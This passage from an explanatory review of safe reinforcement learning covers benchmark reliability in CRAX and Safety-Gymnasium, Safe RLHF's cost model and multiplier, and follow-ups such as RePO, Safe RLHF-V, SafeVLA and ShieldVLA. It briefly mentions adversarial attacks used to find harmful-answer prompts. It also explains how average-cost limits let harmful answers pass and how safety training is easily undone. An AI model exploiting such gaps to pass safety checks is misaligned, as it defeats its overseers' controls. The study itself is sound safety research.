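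They used the speed to measure how many seeds a fair comparison needs. With two seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side. This fell to 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five, and more seeds narrowed it only slowly after that. Three seeds could also make results look more reliable than they were. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to agree.

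In 2023, Ji and colleagues ran their comparison with older code "over 3 seeds", but for the full results they say only "multiple random seeds". If three is typical, many of the gaps between neighbouring algorithms in the table are too small to show a real difference. The uncertainty varies widely between tasks, though. With ten seeds, CRAX's interval was about 5 per cent on Point Goal but still about 30 per cent on the hardest tasks.

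Tuning can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. PPO has a clip setting that restricts how far one update can change the probability of an action. On CRAX's Point Push task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lag's reward from 25 to 81 and that of the PID version from 31 to 81, with cost still about 25. FOCOPS, which has no clip setting, earned 50, more than either earned at 0.3 but less than either earned at 0.1. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, reaching 71 in a longer run with a looser restriction on its updates. I would therefore put little weight on any ranking, including CRAX's own, which uses a clip setting of 0.3, whereas SafePO used 0.2.

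CRAX does support one broad finding of the 2023 experiments, that PPO-Lag is cautious. PPO-Lag met the cost limit in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method, but it seldom earned high rewards. On the hardest version of the leg-lifting task, its cost was 1.4 and its reward was zero.

The PID version again violated the limit less during training but met it less often at the end, in 19 of the 24. The misses were tiny, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. A controller that holds cost right at the limit will often finish slightly above it, which a strict pass mark counts as a failure. This doesn't explain SafePO's much larger overshoots.

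Fixed penalties did worse as tasks got harder. PPO trained on reward minus cost, with the same penalty weight on every task, stayed within the cost limit on 88 per cent of the easiest tasks and 25 per cent of the hardest.

Learning from camera images remains largely unsolved. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on small color images. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods learned anything useful, including plain PPO, which has no cost limit. On the other three, every method earned less reward from a camera on the robot than from sensor readings, and even less from an external camera. Costs were also harder to keep within the limit.

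### How far the CRAX results carry over

CRAX's developers made the inherited navigation tasks harder by adding hazards and goals, and they warn that scores are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results. They compared the two benchmarks directly on only one task, Ant Velocity, which uses the same body and speed threshold in both. They ran PPO-Lag for two million steps with ten seeds, using OmniSafe for the Safety-Gymnasium runs. Agents in both benchmarks reached a reward of about 3,000, with cost oscillating around 25. CRAX's agent reached this level in about 1.0 million steps instead of 1.9 million and overshot the cost limit less.

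This is good evidence that PPO-Lag behaves similarly in the two benchmarks on that task, and it is also an outside check on OmniSafe's PPO-Lag. We can only infer that the findings about seeds, the clip setting and PID control on navigation tasks apply to Safety-Gymnasium. The same is true of the results from images, because CRAX's camera tasks differ from Safety-Gymnasium's construction sites and racetracks. CRAX's training runs also last 500 million steps, fifty times as long as OmniSafe's published runs. The seed problem could well be worse in shorter training, but nobody has shown this for the 2023 table.

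Neither benchmark can show whether an agent would be safe outside a simulator. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to complex real-world uses, and name trials on physical robots as future work. The tasks also leave out most human-centered safety rules, so an agent can score below 1 on every task without ever having encountered a person in its path.

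## Applying the same method to language models and robots

A few lines of code can count every step a simulated robot spends in a hazard zone, but no such code can measure the harm in a language model's answer, because that harm depends on the answer's meaning. The Peking group therefore trained a model on human judgments to predict the cost and kept the rest of the method: PPO, a cost limit and a Lagrange multiplier.

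*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fine-tuning language models. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score well. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed and well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful.

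### How Safe RLHF works

Annotators first check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. The annotators then rank answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The group released a dataset of such judgments, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), with 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities. Annotators agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61 per cent of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, so any cost model trained on these rankings is trained on noisy data.

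The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model needs something more, because a ranking shows only which answer is worse, and a limit needs a fixed point to measure from. Dai and colleagues supply one by adding the safety labels to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2) + \log\sigma(s_1 C_1) + \log\sigma(s_2 C_2)\big]$$

C₁ is the predicted cost of the more harmful answer and C₂ that of the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the less harmful one. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A cost of +2 corresponds to an 88 per cent probability that the answer is harmful, and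 a cost of −4 to a 98 per cent probability that it is safe.

In the last stage the language model is the policy, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a whole answer is an episode. The reward and cost models score only the finished answer, and a penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. PPO in effect maximises (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where R is the reward, C is the cost and λ is the weight on the cost. Helpfulness and harm count equally when λ is 1, and harm has three quarters of the total weight when λ is 3.

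The multiplier follows a logarithmic version of the usual update:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here α is the step size and J_C is the average cost in excess of the limit. With a weight of 1, a step size of 0.1 and an excess of 2, the logarithm of the weight rises from 0 to 0.2, so the new weight is e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the cost then falls to 2 below the limit, the weight drops to about 0.96. The plain rule would have given similar weights, 1.20 and then 1.00, but the logarithmic rule always keeps the weight above zero without needing a floor. Dai and colleagues used smaller step sizes, 0.01 in the first round of training and 0.04 in the next two.

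### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiment began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, collecting new judgments and training new reward and cost models in each round. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training set. They tightened the cost limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two.

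The share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Human judges rated the final model, Beaver-v3, 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. Under the standard Elo formula, Beaver-v3 would win about 89 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Their agreement rate was 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the single preference became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained with Safe RLHF.

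The fall to 2.45 per cent resulted from the entire procedure, including the extra data and the attacks, so it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed. Dai and colleagues provided better evidence of that by training models for comparison with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

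### What Safe RLHF inherited

Six of Safe RLHF's eight authors also wrote OmniSafe, and both projects use the CMDP and PPO-Lag. It is unclear whether the language-model work was built on the robot software, because the projects overlapped. The Safe RLHF and Safety-Gymnasium preprints appeared on the same day in October 2023, and the *BeaverTails* paper had already described Safe RLHF as a "sibling project" that summer. OmniSafe's preprint appeared five months before Safe RLHF's, but Dai and colleagues cite neither OmniSafe nor Safety-Gymnasium. They credit their constrained objective to a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow and colleagues.

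There is no good evidence of shared code either. PKU-Alignment keeps Safe RLHF in its own repository. That repository could still contain code copied from OmniSafe, but the Safe RLHF paper does not describe OmniSafe as a component. The word "foundation" is fair if it means the group's experience with constrained learning, but the claim that Safe RLHF runs on OmniSafe is unproven.

Safe RLHF also changes what an average cost of zero means. In Safety-Gymnasium, a step costs zero or more, so an average of zero would mean that no violation had occurred. Safe RLHF gives safe answers a negative cost, so an average of zero can include many harmful answers.

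### Harmful answers that the average hides

Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the answers have costs of −4 and +2. The average is −1, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. Tightening the limit only partly helps, because costs of −10 and +4 average −3 and would still meet the stricter limit of the later rounds.

Dai and colleagues' stated goal was in fact for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced it with a limit on the average because standard reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". Their remedy, RePO, sets negative costs to zero before averaging:

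$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big]$$

In the example, the costs become 0 and 2 and average 1, so the model fails. Very safe answers no longer make up for harmful ones. During training, RePO uses safe answers only to improve helpfulness and applies the cost penalty only to harmful answers. Because the adjusted cost is never negative, the penalty weight can't fall, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models, using the Peking group's own data and its released reward and cost models.

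| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

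The Llama result for Safe RLHF is a clear case of compensation. The average cost is far below zero, yet the cost model classifies 23 per cent of the answers as harmful. RePO did better on both models without losing helpfulness, whereas Safe RLHF lost a little helpfulness on each.

GPT-4's ratings are the more independent test because the cost model in the other column also guided the training. GPT-4 rated mostly different prompts, and it judged more than a quarter of even RePO's answers unsafe. The Safe RLHF figure of 51.16 per cent is also far below the 97.55 per cent that the group's annotators found for Beaver-v3. The prompts and judges differ, and the model version may too, so neither figure is a general measure of how safe the method makes a model.

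*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also changes the penalty but applies the cut-off after averaging:

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\ 0\big)$$

With the limit d at 0, the example gives max(−1, 0) = 0, and the model passes. This method addresses a different problem, a multiplier that changes during training. It uses a fixed weight, but unlike the fixed penalties that Dai and colleagues tested, its penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that constraining every answer, rather than the average, would make training brittle. That is a reasonable worry about a strict worst-case rule, but RePO trains on an average of the violations and had no trouble doing so on these two models.

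### Safe RLHF-V: answers about images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about pictures. Its new dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 32,000 prompts in 20 categories of harm, with harmful answers graded as minor, moderate or severe. An image can make a harmless-looking question dangerous. One model, Qwen2-VL-7B, gave unsafe answers to 3.6 per cent of the prompts as text alone and 27.6 per cent with the images. In an older dataset, SPA-VL, adding the images raised the figure only from 4.0 to 10.8 per cent.

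The cost model was harder to train than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model picked the preferred answer 82.2 per cent of the time, while the cost model's accuracy was 54.5 per cent, close to chance. With 30,000 comparisons, the reward model reached 86.3 per cent and the cost model 80.4 per cent.

The ordinary multiplier update could make the language model collapse during training, so Ji and colleagues put a ceiling on the weight. In the training run they plot, the weight rose quickly to the ceiling and stayed there while harmful answers became rarer. It then oscillated as the cost hovered near the limit, and finally fell to zero. The ceiling prevents an extreme penalty, but it also stops the weight from rising further if the cost remains too high.

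Ji and colleagues report gains of 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness. These gains seem to be relative to a 50 per cent win rate, a tie with the original model. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, one of three models they trained, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's about 67 per cent of the time for safety and for helpfulness, averaged over five test sets, which is about 17 percentage points above a tie.

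All three models beat their original versions on both qualities in all five test sets. But Safe RLHF-V did not produce the safest models. On BeaverTails-V, PPO trained for safety alone won 95.7 per cent of safety comparisons with LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 57.9 per cent for Safe RLHF-V.

### SafeVLA: robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such models to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. *SafeVLA* has a firmer link to the earlier tools than Safe RLHF does, because its first author, Borong Zhang, is one of OmniSafe's core developers and the paper cites OmniSafe for its constrained framework.

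The simulated homes contain five kinds of danger: tight corners, obstacles that have left the robot's view, fragile items packed close together, objects balanced near an edge, and equipment such as a lit stove. Hand-written rules again set the costs. Touching the stove adds a cost of 1 at that step. A violation that unfolds over several steps, such as hitting an obstacle the robot saw earlier, adds a cost of 1 at its last step.

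The main comparison is with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success but not for safety. Each cell shows the success rate followed by the average cost per episode.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.36 | 75.0% / 4.76 | 86.5% / 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.08 | 91.8% / 7.50 | 92.8% / 0.37 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5% / 43.36 | 45.0% / 18.19 | 63.7% / 8.08 |

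The total cost over the three tasks is 83.58 per cent lower than FLaRe's. Another table in the paper lists the cost of fetching as 8.98, which would make the reduction 82 per cent. The reported 3.85 per cent rise in success is relative and equals about three percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at a fifth of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 violations per episode for finding an object. Like Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits, this limit is relative to an unconstrained agent. An average of eight violations per fetch is still high for a robot in a kitchen.

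SafeVLA's worst episode also had about one thirty-fifth the cost of FLaRe's. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robots tasks they could not complete, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20 and FLaRe's was 71.68, because FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things without making progress.

Much of the benefit came from the training scenes, because a constraint can teach a robot to avoid only the dangers it meets in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same constraint in single rooms without the special dangers, the safety cost of finding an object rose from 1.85 to 5.01, slightly above that of the fixed penalty, and success fell to 64.5 per cent. Unfamiliar colors also raised the safety cost of fetching, from 8.98 to 15.34.

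Zhang and colleagues then ran the pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They give no success rate or violation count, so the test shows that the policy can run on hardware but does not yet measure how safe it is.

### ShieldVLA and other alternatives

*VLSA* (2025) points out that SafeVLA's constraint does not stop a dangerous action once the robot is at work. It proposes a separate layer, which needs no training, to enforce safety limits while the robot acts. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained training but adds a video world model, which predicts what the camera will show after an action, so that the robot's model can learn from predicted future costs.

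Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of an episode. Their safety value for a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

where ℓ is a safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a rule. One violation makes the minimum negative, however safe the rest of the episode is. A neural network learns to estimate this value during training. Where it predicts that the robot can stay safe, the policy trains on reward alone, and elsewhere it trains only on getting back to safety. The margins come from a vision-language model that rates camera images against a list of questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

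Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA in five simulated settings. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot finished the task without a violation, so SafeVLA's success rates are lower than in its own paper.

| Setting | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot indoors | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% |
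| SafeVLA's navigation task | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% |
| SafeVLA's fetching task | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% |

Success rose by 13 percentage points on average. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent, but in their figures the mean of the five reductions is 47 per cent and the combined cost fell by 55 per cent. The smallest gain is on SafeVLA's own navigation task, where ShieldVLA's cost varied by 0.23 across three training runs and SafeVLA has only one reported figure, so the advantage there could be partly luck.

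In a further test on the TurtleBot, Tayal and Nambi kept the new safety estimates but used them in an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The cost was 7.80, already about half of SafeVLA's, but the success rate was only 33 per cent. Switching between reward and recovery raised success to 54 per cent and lowered the cost slightly further. The new estimates therefore seem to account for most of the added safety, and the switching for the added success. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

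### Alignment work without a cost limit

Much of the group's other work on alignment does not use constrained learning. Its 2023 survey, *AI Alignment*, covers the field from human feedback to interpretability and governance. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a later study led by Jiaming Ji, examines why safety training is easy to undo and finds that further fine-tuning tends to pull models back towards the behavior they learned in pre-training. This is a problem for any fine-tuning method, including Safe RLHF. The group's Aligner project trains a small second model to correct a language model's answers.

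The Safe RLHF-V project also includes a safeguard that works without a constraint, a filter called Beaver-Guard-V. It checks questions and answers and has the model try again when an answer is unsafe. It classified 85 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 64 per cent for Meta's Llama Guard, but flagged a fifth of the safe ones as harmful.
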